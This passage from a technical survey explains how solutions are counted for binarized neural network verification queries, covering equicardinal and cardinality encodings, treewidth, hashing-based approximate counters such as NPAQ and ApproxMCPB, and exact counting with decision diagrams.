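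The user must choose the projection set correctly. The trojan query on f₂ has two solutions, the inputs 001 and 011. If the projection set contains only x₁ and x₃, the count falls to 1 because the two inputs differ only in x₂. Adding a variable that the inputs determine, such as y, does not change the count. Baluta and colleagues' tool writes the projection set into the formula file, where their counter reads it.

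### Two lemmas about equicardinal encodings

Baluta and colleagues prove two facts that make equicardinal encodings usable for whole networks. The first is that the projected count of an equicardinal encoding equals the original count:

1. Let A be the set of solutions of φ, and let B be the set of solutions of ψ with the auxiliary variables dropped.
2. Every solution of φ extends to a solution of ψ, so every member of A is in B, and B is at least as large as A.
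3. Every solution of ψ gives a solution of φ, so every member of B is in A, and A is at least as large as B.

The two sets are therefore identical, so the encoding also preserves which inputs are solutions.

The second lemma concerns joining formulas with "and". Suppose that ψ₁ and ψ₂ are equicardinal encodings of φ₁ and φ₂, and that no auxiliary variable of either encoding occurs in the other. Then ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ is an equicardinal encoding of φ₁ ∧ φ₂:

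1. Take an assignment that satisfies φ₁ and φ₂. It extends to a solution of ψ₁ and, separately, to a solution of ψ₂.
2. The two extensions assign different auxiliary variables, so they can't conflict. Together they satisfy ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂.
3. In the other direction, a solution of ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ satisfies both encodings. Dropping the auxiliary variables gives an assignment that satisfies φ₁ and φ₂.

The result extends to any number of constraints by repetition. An encoder can therefore translate each neuron and the property separately, then join the translations. If each of 400 neurons had one free auxiliary variable, the plain count would be 2⁴⁰⁰ times too high, but the projected count would be correct.

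The condition about auxiliary variables is necessary. For example, (x₁ ∨ z) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬z) is an equicardinal encoding of "x₁ or x₂", and (x₃ ∨ w) ∧ (x₄ ∨ ¬w) is one of "x₃ or x₄". Together they allow the correct nine settings of the four inputs. If both encodings use z, only seven remain. The setting in which only x₁ and x₄ are true is excluded, because the first encoding requires z to be false and the second requires it to be true.

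Baluta and colleagues instead word the condition as a requirement that the two encodings share exactly the original variables. Read literally, this allows an auxiliary variable of one encoding to be an original variable of the other, and the lemma can then fail. Suppose the first constraint is x, encoded as x ∧ v, and the second is ¬v, encoded as itself. Setting x true and v false satisfies both constraints, but no assignment satisfies both encodings.

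*Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) applies the stricter rule to systems of constraints in general, giving each constraint its own auxiliary variables before joining the encodings. Sharing an auxiliary variable still preserves the number of solutions when the clauses define it in both directions, because every formula that uses it then forces it to take the same value. The partial counts that Cheng and colleagues share between neurons meet this requirement if the clauses define every gate of the counting circuit in both directions.

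### Why hidden neurons add no solutions

A hidden neuron's output v doesn't need the same caution as y₁, even though the network's user never asked about it. The constraint v ⇔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ D) determines v once the inputs are known.

Two solutions of the network's constraints that agree on every input bit are the same solution, because the inputs determine the first layer's outputs, which determine the second layer's, and so on up to the predicted class. Baluta and colleagues call the inputs an independent support, a set of variables whose values fix all the others. The three-input network's constraints therefore had exactly eight solutions among 512 assignments, one for each setting of the three input bits.

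The same argument applies inside each neuron if the clauses define every auxiliary variable in both directions. In the sequential counter with four clauses per cell, each running total follows from the one before it, so the encoding is parsimonious. Binary adder encodings are also parsimonious when the clauses fully define each sum bit and carry bit. Baluta and colleagues strongly suspect that adder networks are equicardinal but don't prove it, and this argument proves it for adders defined in that way.

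### What goes wrong when a neuron is encoded in one direction

The one-way comparator gave the right count after projection, but a neuron with one-way clauses may not, because its output feeds other neurons. The table gives the counts for f₂ when the formula contains only one direction of the equivalence v₁ ⇔ (x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2). They are projected onto the three inputs, with x₃ fixed to 1.

| Constraint on v₁ | Inputs with y = 0 | Inputs with y = 1 |
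|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 2 | 2 |
| Only v₁ ⇒ (x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Only (x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2) ⇒ v₁ | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, v₁ may be false even when both inputs are true. A false v₁ makes y false, so all four input combinations seem to produce output 0. Two of them also produce output 1 in the same formula, which no real network could do. Projection can't remove this error because the wrong solutions differ from the right ones in their input values.

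A yes-or-no query can also give a wrong answer. If a solver used the second row's constraint to check whether f₂ can output 0 when x₁ and x₃ are both true, it would report a violation that doesn't exist. Running the network on the reported input would expose the mistake, but there is no such simple test for a count of several million.

One direction is enough for a constraint that only has to hold, such as the limit on flipped pixels. In Wynn's description of sorting networks, an "at most" constraint needs one set of three clauses per comparator, an "at least" constraint needs the other set, and an equality needs both. A hidden neuron also needs both directions, because the rest of the network depends on v when it is true and when it is false, particularly since later neurons may give it a weight of +1 or −1.

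This exposes a gap in the proof by Baluta and colleagues. Their lemma about cardinality networks covers only constraints that must hold, where the last sorted output is fixed to true. In their main theorem, they apply the lemma to neurons, for which that output can also be false. With the three-clause comparator from their example, the output could be false even when enough inputs are true, which is the error in the second row. The theorem holds if every comparator has all six clauses.

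### Parsimony and treewidth of the standard encodings

In *Counting Solutions under Cardinality Constraints* (2025), Bannach and Hecher examined which of the standard encodings are parsimonious and which keep the formula's structure simple enough for a model counter to exploit.

Treewidth measures that structure. It is defined on a graph that has one point for each variable and joins two variables if they occur together in a clause. A tree decomposition of this graph is a tree whose nodes are sets of variables, called bags. Any two joined variables must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition.

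The implications x₁ → x₂, x₂ → x₃ and x₃ → x₄, for example, form a chain. The bags {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₃, x₄} decompose it, so its treewidth is 1. Adding x₄ → x₁ closes the chain into a ring and raises the treewidth to 2. If every pair among n variables shares a clause, the treewidth is n − 1. Exact counters tend to be fast when the treewidth is small, because they can process a few variables at a time.

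The table gives Bannach and Hecher's conclusions. The last column shows how the treewidth can grow in the worst case when an encoder adds a constraint on n variables.

| Encoding | Parsimonious in theory | Parsimonious in PySAT | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary variables | yes | yes | proportional to n |
| Sequential counter | no | no | proportional to n |
| Sorting network | yes | no | at least proportional to log n |
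| Totaliser | yes | no | proportional to n |

The entry for sorting networks is only a lower limit, so it doesn't show that they are better than the others.

The results on parsimony apply only to the particular sets of clauses studied. Bannach and Hecher study a sequential counter with one-way clauses, which fails because its running total can rise without a true literal. The two-way version doesn't have this fault. Sorting networks and totalisers preserve the number of solutions in theory but not in PySAT, probably because the library leaves out one direction, as Wynn's one-way versions do. Bannach and Hecher warn that another implementation of the same encoding could behave differently. Enumerating the solutions of a small case, as Wynn did, is therefore a sensible check before using a plain counter.

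Some very compact encodings fail for a different reason. The grid compression of Krapivin and colleagues only requires the occupied columns to go to distinct destinations, so a single true input already has three valid choices. Another compact construction from the earlier section encodes "at least k" and "at most k − 1" separately and uses v to switch one off. If the disabled part has 100 free auxiliary variables, the plain count includes each input 2¹⁰⁰ times. Both constructions give correct projected counts.

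An encoding increases treewidth through the order in which it reads its literals. Bannach and Hecher prove this for the sequential counter. They start with a ring of n variables, which has treewidth 2. A counter that reads the variables in another order links variables that are far apart on the ring. They show that some order turns the ring into a graph that resembles a random graph with three edges at every vertex, and such graphs almost always have treewidth proportional to n. The same construction works for the totaliser, which links the two variables in each of its lowest merges.

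### Counters that follow the formula's structure

Bannach and Hecher choose the order of counting from a tree decomposition of the rest of the formula. Each bag gets its own counter for the literals in its part of the tree. The count starts at zero in the outermost bags. A bag responsible for a literal adds 1 if the literal is true, and a bag where branches meet adds their counts. Every step is an equivalence, so the encoding is parsimonious.

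Familiar encodings reappear as special cases. A decomposition with a single bag leads to the encoding without auxiliary variables, a path leads to the sequential counter, and a balanced tree leads to the totaliser. The counters can store their totals in unary or in binary, and the encoder can first rearrange the decomposition into a balanced tree. Here are the guarantees for adding "at most k" to a formula with a decomposition of width w, with logarithms in base 2 rounded up:

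| Version | Treewidth is at most | With w = 2 and k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | w + 3k + 6 | 158 |
| Binary | w + 3 log(k + 1) + 3 | 23 |
| Unary, balanced tree | 4w + 3k + 9 | 167 |
| Binary, balanced tree | 4w + 3 log(k + 1) + 6 | 32 |

A unary counter's treewidth can't be much lower, because its variables form a grid of n − k by k + 1 cells, and a grid's treewidth is at least the length of its shorter side. Binary counters come close to the limit, since any encoding of "at least half of n" has treewidth at least proportional to log n.

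### Experiments on hand-made graphs

Bannach and Hecher tested the encodings by counting solutions for 190 artificial graphs. The task was to delete as few points as possible so that the rest can be coloured red and blue so that no two neighbours share a colour. Each graph is a chain of stars in which triangles replace some of the leaves, and the smallest solution deletes one corner of every triangle. Without the limit on deletions, all the formulas have treewidth 2.

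The standard encodings regularly raised the treewidth above 500 and sometimes above 2,000. The exact counter was d4, and the time limit was 600 seconds per graph, including building the formula.

| Encoding | Graphs solved |
|---|---|
| Best PySAT encoding (sequential counter) | about 12% |
| Structure-aware, unary or binary | 37% |
| Structure-aware, unary, balanced tree | slightly more |
| Structure-aware, binary, balanced tree | 100% |

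Two other exact counters gave similar results. Bannach and Hecher did not expect such a large gain from the last version, since the binary counter on the original tree was no faster than the unary one. They suspect that the last version combines low treewidth with few auxiliary variables.

The experiment measures how much harder high treewidth makes counting, but it provides little evidence about overcounting. Every solution deletes exactly as many points as the limit allows, and Wynn's analysis shows that a one-way sequential counter has a single solution in that case. So even an encoding that overcounts in general should have returned the right totals here.

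The benchmark also shows why a parsimonious cardinality encoding doesn't always remove the need for projection. For a graph with m triangles, the formula has 2·4ᵐ solutions, which Bannach and Hecher give as the number of smallest deletion sets. But the formula also contains variables for the colours, so the same deletion set can appear in several solutions. For example, when the deleted corner of a triangle is the one attached to the star, the other two corners can be coloured in two ways. A smallest deletion set contains any one corner of each triangle, so there are 3ᵐ different sets. With two triangles, the formula has 32 solutions but there are only nine smallest deletion sets, and a counter would have to project onto the deletion variables to count them correctly.

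None of these graphs resembles a neural network. The guarantees cover one constraint added to an already simple formula, whereas a fully connected layer consists of many constraints on the same inputs. If a layer has m neurons and n inputs, and each neuron has its own counter, totaliser or adder, then merging each neuron's variables into a single point leaves a graph in which every neuron is connected to every input. This graph has treewidth min(m, n), and merging connected points never increases treewidth, so the original formula's treewidth is at least min(m, n). For the largest network of Baluta and colleagues, with 100 inputs and 200 neurons in the first layer, it is at least 100 with any of these encodings. Sparse networks avoid this bound because each neuron is connected to only a few inputs, so structure-aware encodings are more promising there.

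## How can solutions be counted approximately, with a guarantee?

A hashing-based counter randomly divides a formula's solutions into many small groups, uses a SAT solver to list the solutions in one group, and multiplies that group's size by the number of groups. The median of repeated estimates is within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen probability. Unlike plain random testing, the method still works when solutions are extremely rare, but it can be slow because every step relies on a SAT solver.

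### Exact counting is #P-hard

#P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula is as hard as any problem in #P, and Baluta and colleagues show that counting for BNNs is at least as hard. They encode the formula as a network with an "or" neuron for each clause and an "and" neuron that combines them. This preserves the count if each variable has a single input.

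For example, the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) has four solutions, and the corresponding network outputs +1 on four of the eight inputs. A fast exact counter for BNNs could therefore also count the solutions of CNF formulas quickly and exactly.

The published proof also needs a bias of m − 1, rather than m, for an "or" neuron with m inputs. With a bias of m, the sum is zero when every literal is false, so the neuron would output +1 on every input.

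Exact counting is probably much harder than SAT. Toda proved in 1989 that one call to an exact counter is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes whose first level is NP.

### Random sampling and rare events

A simpler way to estimate a count is to run the network on random inputs and record how often the property holds. Whether this is good enough depends on the guarantee that the user wants. With the tolerance ε and error probability δ from the first section, an estimate r of a true count C must satisfy

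Pr[ C/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)·C ] ≥ 1 − δ

Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), uses ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default, so its estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 0.8.

Sampling meets this guarantee easily when the property holds for a large share of inputs. A tester can keep drawing inputs until the property has held six times, then divide six by the number of draws to estimate the share. If the property holds for 10% of inputs, this takes about 60 draws on average.

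Now suppose the property holds for a share of 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, about one in 1.1 trillion. A million random inputs would have less than one chance in a million of including even one such input. If none turned up, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is below about three in a million, more than three million times the true value. Finding six such inputs would take 6.6 trillion draws on average, or about 136 days at 560,000 classifications a second, the speed of the chip that Harary and colleagues describe. For a share of 2⁻⁶⁰, it would take about 390,000 years.

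Such a property may still hold for a huge number of inputs. With 96 input bits, a share of 2⁻⁴⁰ is 2⁵⁶ inputs, or about 72 quadrillion.

Sampling controls the absolute error regardless of network size. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any share of inputs to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A user who only needs to know whether a failure rate is nearer 1% or 10% does not need a model counter. The counter is useful for distinguishing a share of 2⁻⁴⁰ from one of 2⁻⁵⁰, or from zero.

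### Splitting the solutions with parity constraints

A parity constraint, or XOR constraint, fixes whether the number of true variables in some set is odd or even. To build a random one, the counter tosses a coin for each input bit to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to choose odd or even.

Any particular input satisfies such a constraint with probability ½. The outcomes for two different inputs are independent because the inputs differ in at least one bit, and a separate coin toss determines whether that bit is in the constraint. A single constraint therefore keeps about half of the solutions, and m constraints keep about one in 2ᵐ. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces the idea to Valiant's work on formulas with a unique solution.

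The neuron "at least 3 of 5" is small enough to check by hand. Of its 32 inputs, 16 make it output true. Suppose that the coin tosses produce one constraint on x₁, x₃ and x₄ and another on x₂ and x₃. Together they divide the 16 solutions into four cells:

| Parity of x₁, x₃, x₄ | Parity of x₂, x₃ | Solutions in the cell | Estimate (× 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 5 | 20 |
| even | odd | 4 | 16 |
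| odd | even | 3 | 12 |
| odd | odd | 4 | 16 |

The counter searches only one of these cells, say the third. The SAT solver finds a solution, for example 01101, and the counter adds a clause that excludes it. The solver then finds 11110 and 11111 in the same way, after which the cell has no solutions left. Multiplying the three solutions by the four cells gives an estimate of 12. If two further runs with new constraints gave 16 and 20, the median would be 16, which happens to be the exact count.

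For a real query, the counter also has to find a suitable number of constraints, m. It adds constraints if a cell contains more solutions than a fixed limit, and removes some if the cell is empty. Extra constraints never make a cell larger, so the counter can search for m by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 96 input bits, this takes about seven trials instead of up to 96.

The property with 2⁵⁶ solutions needs about 50 constraints, which leave 2⁶ = 64 solutions per cell on average. If the chosen cell holds 61, the estimate is 61 · 2⁵⁰, about 5% below the true count. The solver finds 61 inputs, whereas sampling would need trillions of draws.

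If the whole formula has fewer solutions than the limit, the counter lists them all without adding any constraints, and the count is exact. In particular, it returns zero only if the solver has proved that there are no solutions.

To give a projected count, the parity constraints and the excluding clauses must cover only the input bits.

### What precision and confidence cost

The tolerance ε determines how many solutions a cell should contain. Let μ be the average number per cell. Because any two solutions behave independently, the variance of the number in a cell is at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

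Pr[ the number differs from μ by more than tμ ] ≤ 1/(t²μ)

For ε = 0.8, the number of solutions in a cell may fall to μ/1.8, so t = 4/9 and the failure probability is at most 5.1/μ. An average of 50 solutions per cell keeps this bound near 10%. For ε = 0.1, t = 1/11 and the bound is 121/μ, so keeping it near 10% takes an average of about 1,210 solutions per cell, and the solver has to list 24 times as many. A full proof must also account for the counter choosing m after examining the cells.

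The error probability δ determines the number of runs. If each run fails with probability 10%, the median of three runs can fail only when at least two do, which has a probability of 2.8%. With five runs, the median's failure probability is below 0.9%.

Measurements by Baluta and colleagues fit this pattern. They cover three fairness queries on a network with 70 hidden neurons and 66 input bits, with times given in hours.

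| Sensitive attribute | ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 0.34 | 8.79 | over 24 |
| Race | 0.27 | 3.10 | 14.68 |
| Gender | 0.27 | 3.23 | 15.48 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplied the running time by 11 to 26. The estimates changed by at most about 10%, so the loose setting was far more accurate than its guarantee. This is limited evidence, from three queries on one network, but a later experiment gave the same result.

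### Why this doesn't contradict the hardness result

Even approximate counting is hard. To meet the guarantee, an approximate counter must return zero when there are no solutions and a positive estimate otherwise, so it also decides satisfiability. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no randomised algorithm can approximate BNN counts in polynomial time for every tolerance, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it is allowed to sometimes answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", and few researchers expect it to contain all of NP.

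The hashing method leaves the hard part of approximate counting to a SAT solver. Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that approximate counting takes only polynomial time if a program can ask an oracle to solve NP problems and each question counts as one step. In the counter that NPAQ uses, the number of solver calls grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, but each call takes exponential time in the worst case.

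The guarantee therefore holds only if the counter finishes, which it may not do in a reasonable time. If it does finish, and the encoding and programs are correct, its estimate meets the stated tolerance with the stated probability. Stockmeyer's method remained impractical for about two decades, until SAT solvers became fast enough to replace the oracle.

### NPAQ's results on 84 networks

NPAQ encodes the neural network and the property as a formula, using the cardinality networks described earlier, and passes it to ApproxMC3, an existing hashing-based counter. Baluta and colleagues tested it on four architectures. The smallest has two hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, and the largest has three of 200, 100 and 100. They trained each architecture on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and on census records. They saved copies at several stages of training and treated each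 copy as a separate network.

The 2019 preprint gives the size of these 84 networks as 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and the published version gives it as 4,692 to 53,010. The ranges differ because the published version counts four batch normalisation constants for each hidden neuron and takes its lower end from the smallest census network.

Each query had one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 24 hours. NPAQ solved 1,025 of the 1,056 formulas, or 97.1%:

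| Queries | Networks | Formulas | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ordinary training | 4 | 480 | 26 |
| Robustness, training against attacks | 16 | 480 | 0 |
| Trojan triggers | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Fairness | 4 | 36 | 0 |

Encoding took at most a minute, even for formulas with 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, so counting took up nearly all of the running time. NPAQ solved 93.2% of the formulas in the first 12 hours and only another 3.9% in the next 12.

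Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest architecture. Baluta and colleagues attribute this to depth, but that architecture also has the most neurons and weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Timeouts also became more common with more flipped pixels. On the largest network with ordinary training, one query out of 30 timed out with three flips, four with four flips and 17 with five. The number of solutions had little effect on the time, as one would expect, because the counter lists only a small cell however many solutions there are.

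Trying all the inputs was an option on every robustness query in this benchmark, which makes the failures with five flips harder to excuse. An image of 100 pixels has C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 neighbours at exactly five flips. One run of the largest network takes about 51,000 one-bit multiplications, and a processor can do 64 of those at once. A program that ran the network a million times a second would get an exact count in about 75 seconds.

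The trojan and fairness queries have 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, which is too many to enumerate, but sampling would have worked for nearly all of these queries. Apart from one share that rounds to 0.00%, the smallest share that Baluta and colleagues report for them is 0.15%, and finding six cases at that rate takes about 4,000 random draws on average. The benchmark therefore shows how large a network the counter can handle, but it includes few of the rare events that justify using a counter. A counter is useful for the 0.00% share, because sampling can't establish that a property never holds.

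### Neurons and parities in one solver

The parity constraints make the formula harder to solve. A standard random constraint covers half of the variables on average, and long constraints slow SAT solvers down (Meel and Akshay, *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, 2020). With 96 input bits, the average constraint has 48 variables, and writing it without auxiliary variables would take 2⁴⁷ clauses. A more compact encoding doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015), parity constraints are fundamentally hard for resolution, the form of proof that underlies clause learning.

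Solvers such as CryptoMiniSat therefore store parity constraints directly as linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, then finds consequences that follow only from combining constraints. For example, subtracting x₂ + x₃ = 0 from x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 gives x₁ = 1.

NPAQ, however, still encodes the neurons as clauses. In *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, Yang and Meel (2021) built a solver that handles linear inequalities and parity constraints without translating either into clauses. They started from RoundingSat, the pseudo-Boolean solver from the earlier section on search, and added CryptoMiniSat's elimination method. Each neuron can then be encoded as two linear inequalities, and the counter's random constraints stay as parities.

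The first version brought almost no improvement because it worked out every consequence of the inequalities before checking the parity constraints, and much of that work was useless. Yang and Meel illustrate this with a chain of variables in which each false variable forces the next to be false, and every three consecutive variables must include an odd number of true ones. If the solver sets x₁ to false, x₂ and x₃ become false, which already violates the first parity constraint. The first version still continues down the whole chain before checking that constraint, and repeats this after every conflict. With 3,000 variables, it makes about 1.5 million assignments, when a few thousand would be enough.

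They tried three remedies:

- The eager version checks the parity constraints after each step of reasoning on the inequalities.
- The shared version checks both kinds of constraint for each newly assigned variable.
- The mixed version keeps the original order, but whenever a parity constraint contributes to a conflict, it saves the relevant consequence as an inequality. If the same situation arises again, the solver detects it without consulting the parity constraints.

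Yang and Meel combined the solver with the ApproxMC algorithm to make ApproxMCPB. They tested it on 1,076 BNN queries with a limit of 5,000 seconds and NPAQ's default tolerance and error probability. The last column gives the average time, counting each unsolved query as 10,000 seconds.

| Counter | Type of count | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxMCPB, mixed | approximate | 912 | 1,822 s |
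| ApproxMCPB, shared | approximate | 892 | 2,017 s |
| ApproxMCPB, eager | approximate | 892 | 2,042 s |
| ApproxMCPB, first version | approximate | 804 | 2,755 s |
| ApproxMC4, from clauses | approximate | 802 | 3,305 s |
| Best exact counter (GPMC), from clauses | exact | 511 | 5,713 s |

Avoiding clauses therefore helped little until the two kinds of reasoning worked well together. The mixed version, ApproxMCPB, was faster than ApproxMC4 on almost every query, usually by a factor of 1 to 100, and the speedup didn't depend on the number of solutions. ApproxMC4 still solved seven queries that ApproxMCPB could not. The opposite approach, which rewrites the parity constraints as inequalities with auxiliary variables, solved nearly 200 fewer queries than ApproxMCPB.

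The speedup did not reduce accuracy. With the same random seed, both approximate counters draw the same parity constraints and list the solutions in the same cell, so they return the same estimate. On the queries that some exact counter also solved, ApproxMCPB's estimates were off by 3.7% on average, while the guarantee allows 80%. This average includes any queries with so few solutions that the counter listed them all, which makes the error zero. It excludes the queries that no exact counter solved, though the guarantee covers those too.

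### Shorter constraints and native neurons

Shortening the parity constraints, by including each variable with a probability below ½, can speed up a hashing-based counter further. However, the cells may then be less even in size. For example, if a constraint contains only one variable and every solution gives that variable the same value, one cell will contain all the solutions and the other none. Meel and Akshay prove that a particular choice of sparse constraints still keeps the cell sizes close enough to the average. They describe their counter as the first to run faster with sparse constraints while keeping guarantees as strong as those of the standard method.

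ApproxMC-BNN, the counter in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, runs on CryptoMiniSat-BNN and handles each neuron's reified cardinality constraint directly, alongside ordinary clauses and parity constraints. The paper attributes a significant gain in counting speed to the lack of auxiliary variables in this format. The guarantee still holds because a machine-checked proof of the ApproxMC algorithm covers Boolean constraints of any kind, since the method only requires a solver that can list the solutions in a cell.

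## When can the count be exact?

An exact count is feasible for a BNN with a few dozen inputs, or for a larger one if the query covers only a small region around one image. One main type of exact counter searches through the possible assignments, splits the formula into independent parts and stores the count of each part it finishes. The other compiles the formula into a decision diagram, a graph from which it can read off the count. Both save work when different partial inputs leave the same problem to solve, which is common with one neuron but rare with a wide layer.

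### Splitting and caching

A SAT solver can stop at the first solution, but an exact counter has to account for all of them. Search-based counters branch, propagate and learn as a SAT solver does. Yang, Lai and Meel (2025), in *On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting*, describe how such a counter also keeps track of the number of solutions:

- When it branches on a variable, it adds the counts of the two branches.
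- When the remaining constraints fall into parts with no variables in common, it multiplies the counts of the parts.
- When it meets a part that it has already counted in another branch, it looks up the stored result.

For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄) splits into two parts with three solutions each, so the count is 3 · 3 = 9. The constraint "at least 2 of 3" can't be split, but the counter can still save work by storing results. Setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false leaves "x₃ must be true", as does setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true. The counter solves this remainder once and reuses the result.

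Yang, Lai and Meel's counter, PBMC, recognises a repeated subproblem by comparing the unassigned variables, the open constraints, and the gap in each open constraint. For a cardinality constraint, the gap is the number of true literals still needed, so it depends on how many literals are already true, not which ones.

### Counting "at least 2 of 3" on a diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each internal node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for false and one for true. Following the edges for a given input leads to a leaf marked 1 or 0, which is the function's value. All paths test the variables in the same order, and nodes that would behave identically are merged.

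The BDD for "at least 2 of 3" has four decision nodes. Counting its solutions starts at the bottom:

| Node | Variable tested | If false | If true | Solutions from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | x₃, after one true input | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | x₂, after a true x₁ | C | leaf 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A | x₂, after a false x₁ | leaf 0 | C | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Top | x₁ | A | B | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The second row has a 2 because a true x₂ satisfies the formula before x₃ is tested, so both values of x₃ give a solution. The total of four matches the truth table. Node C is the remainder that the search-based counter stored, and two edges lead to it.

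This procedure visits each node once, so its time is proportional to the size of the diagram, however many solutions there are. For "at least k of n", Zhang and colleagues build a diagram with k(n − k + 1) decision nodes and two leaves. The diagram for "at least 50 of 100" has 2,552 nodes, while the constraint has more than 2⁹⁹ solutions. The sequential counter needed 2,550 variables, the same as the number of decision nodes here, because both methods keep track of a running total.

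A whole layer is much harder to handle than a single neuron, because its diagram has to keep a separate total for each neuron. After 50 of 100 inputs, one neuron has at most 51 possible totals, and two neurons have at most 51² = 2,601 combinations. With nine neurons the limit is 51⁹, which exceeds the 2⁵⁰ ways to set those 50 inputs. For nine or more neurons, the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that any two of these settings lead to the same node.

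The order of the variables can also matter. For one neuron, every order gives a diagram of the same size. But when n pairs of variables must agree, x₁ with y₁, x₂ with y₂ and so on, the diagram grows in proportion to n if each y directly follows its x. It grows exponentially if all the x's come first, because each combination of their values then needs its own node. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general.

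### One diagram per class

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this growth by compiling the network only for the inputs the query covers. They introduced the method in 2021 as BDD4BNN. The journal version, *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), adds parallel computation and renames the tool BNNQuanalyst.

A region can consist of all images within a given Hamming distance of an original. It can also consist of all images that agree with the original outside a chosen set of pixels. The tool then works through the network block by block:

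1. It builds a diagram of the region. A limit on flipped pixels is a cardinality constraint, so the construction for neurons works here too.
2. It builds a diagram for each neuron in the first block, ties it to the neuron's output variable, and joins these diagrams with the region's.
3. It removes the input variables from a copy of the result, which leaves the set of output patterns that the region can produce. The next block's diagram has to be correct only for those patterns.
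4. It composes the diagrams of successive blocks and eliminates the hidden variables between them.
5. For each class, it adds the comparisons with the other classes. The result is a diagram of the inputs in the region that receive that class.

In the three-input network from the earlier sections, the region of at most one flip around 111 contains 111, 011, 101 and 110. The first three inputs make all five hidden neurons true, and 110 makes only v₅ false, so the output neuron has to be encoded for two of the 32 patterns. The diagram for output 1 contains three inputs and the diagram for output 0 contains one. The region has four inputs, so the number of violations is 4 − 3 = 1.

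With the restriction in step 3, the tool took 0.42 seconds on one worker to build the diagrams for two flips on a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. Without it, the tool hadn't finished after eight hours. In step 2, joining the neurons' diagrams in pairs, then joining the results in pairs, keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller than adding one neuron at a time. This made the tool 2.3 to 4.0 times as fast in six sequential tests.

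Starting from clauses doesn't work nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues tried to compile diagrams from 12 formulas produced by NPAQ, the approximate counter from the previous section. The formulas had between 340,000 and 5.8 million variables, and none compiled within eight hours. For the same queries, building the diagrams directly from the neurons took between a third of a second and half an hour.

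### All inputs, or a few flips

The method can count over every possible input only for very small networks. Zhang and colleagues tested five networks trained on shrunken MNIST digits, with a limit of eight hours. The number of nodes is the total across the ten classes.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Nodes | One worker | 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.9% | 16,834 | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |
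| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.1% | 19,535 | 13 s | 1 s |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.7% | 5.1 million | 207 s | 13 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 153 million | 40 min | 111 s |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | – | over 8 h | over 8 h |

The last network has only ten hidden neurons, and the first is barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues included these networks to test the algorithm, and nobody would deploy them. The diagrams do compress the problem, though. The 36-input network has 69 billion possible inputs, about 450 for every node in its diagram.

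The count can be exact for much larger networks if it is limited to a region. The largest network in the experiments has 784 inputs, the full size of an MNIST image, and 200 hidden neurons in four layers. The table below gives average times on one worker for ten images per network. For comparison, it also gives the time brute force would take to run a network on every image in the region, at the previous section's assumed speed of a million runs a second.

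| Inputs | Hidden layers | Up to 3 flips | Up to 4 flips | Up to 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 20 | 2.8 s | 61 s | 14 min |
| 100 | 100 | 33 s | 13 min | 3.9 h |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 43 s | 11 min | 4.8 h (7 images) |
| 100 | brute force | 0.2 s | 4 s | 79 s |
| 784 | 100 | 8.6 min | 2.5 h (6 images) | none finished |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10 s | 40 s | 12 min |
| 784 | brute force | 80 s | 4.4 h | 28 days |

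The experiments on 100-pixel images show that the method works but not that it is needed, because trying every input within the flip limit would be faster than building diagrams, usually by a wide margin. For the network with a single layer of 100 neurons, using 39 workers cut the time at five flips from 3.9 hours to 12 minutes, which is still slower than brute force on one core.

Flipping up to five of the deep network's 784 inputs gives 2.45 trillion possible images. The tool counted the violations among them in 12 minutes on average.

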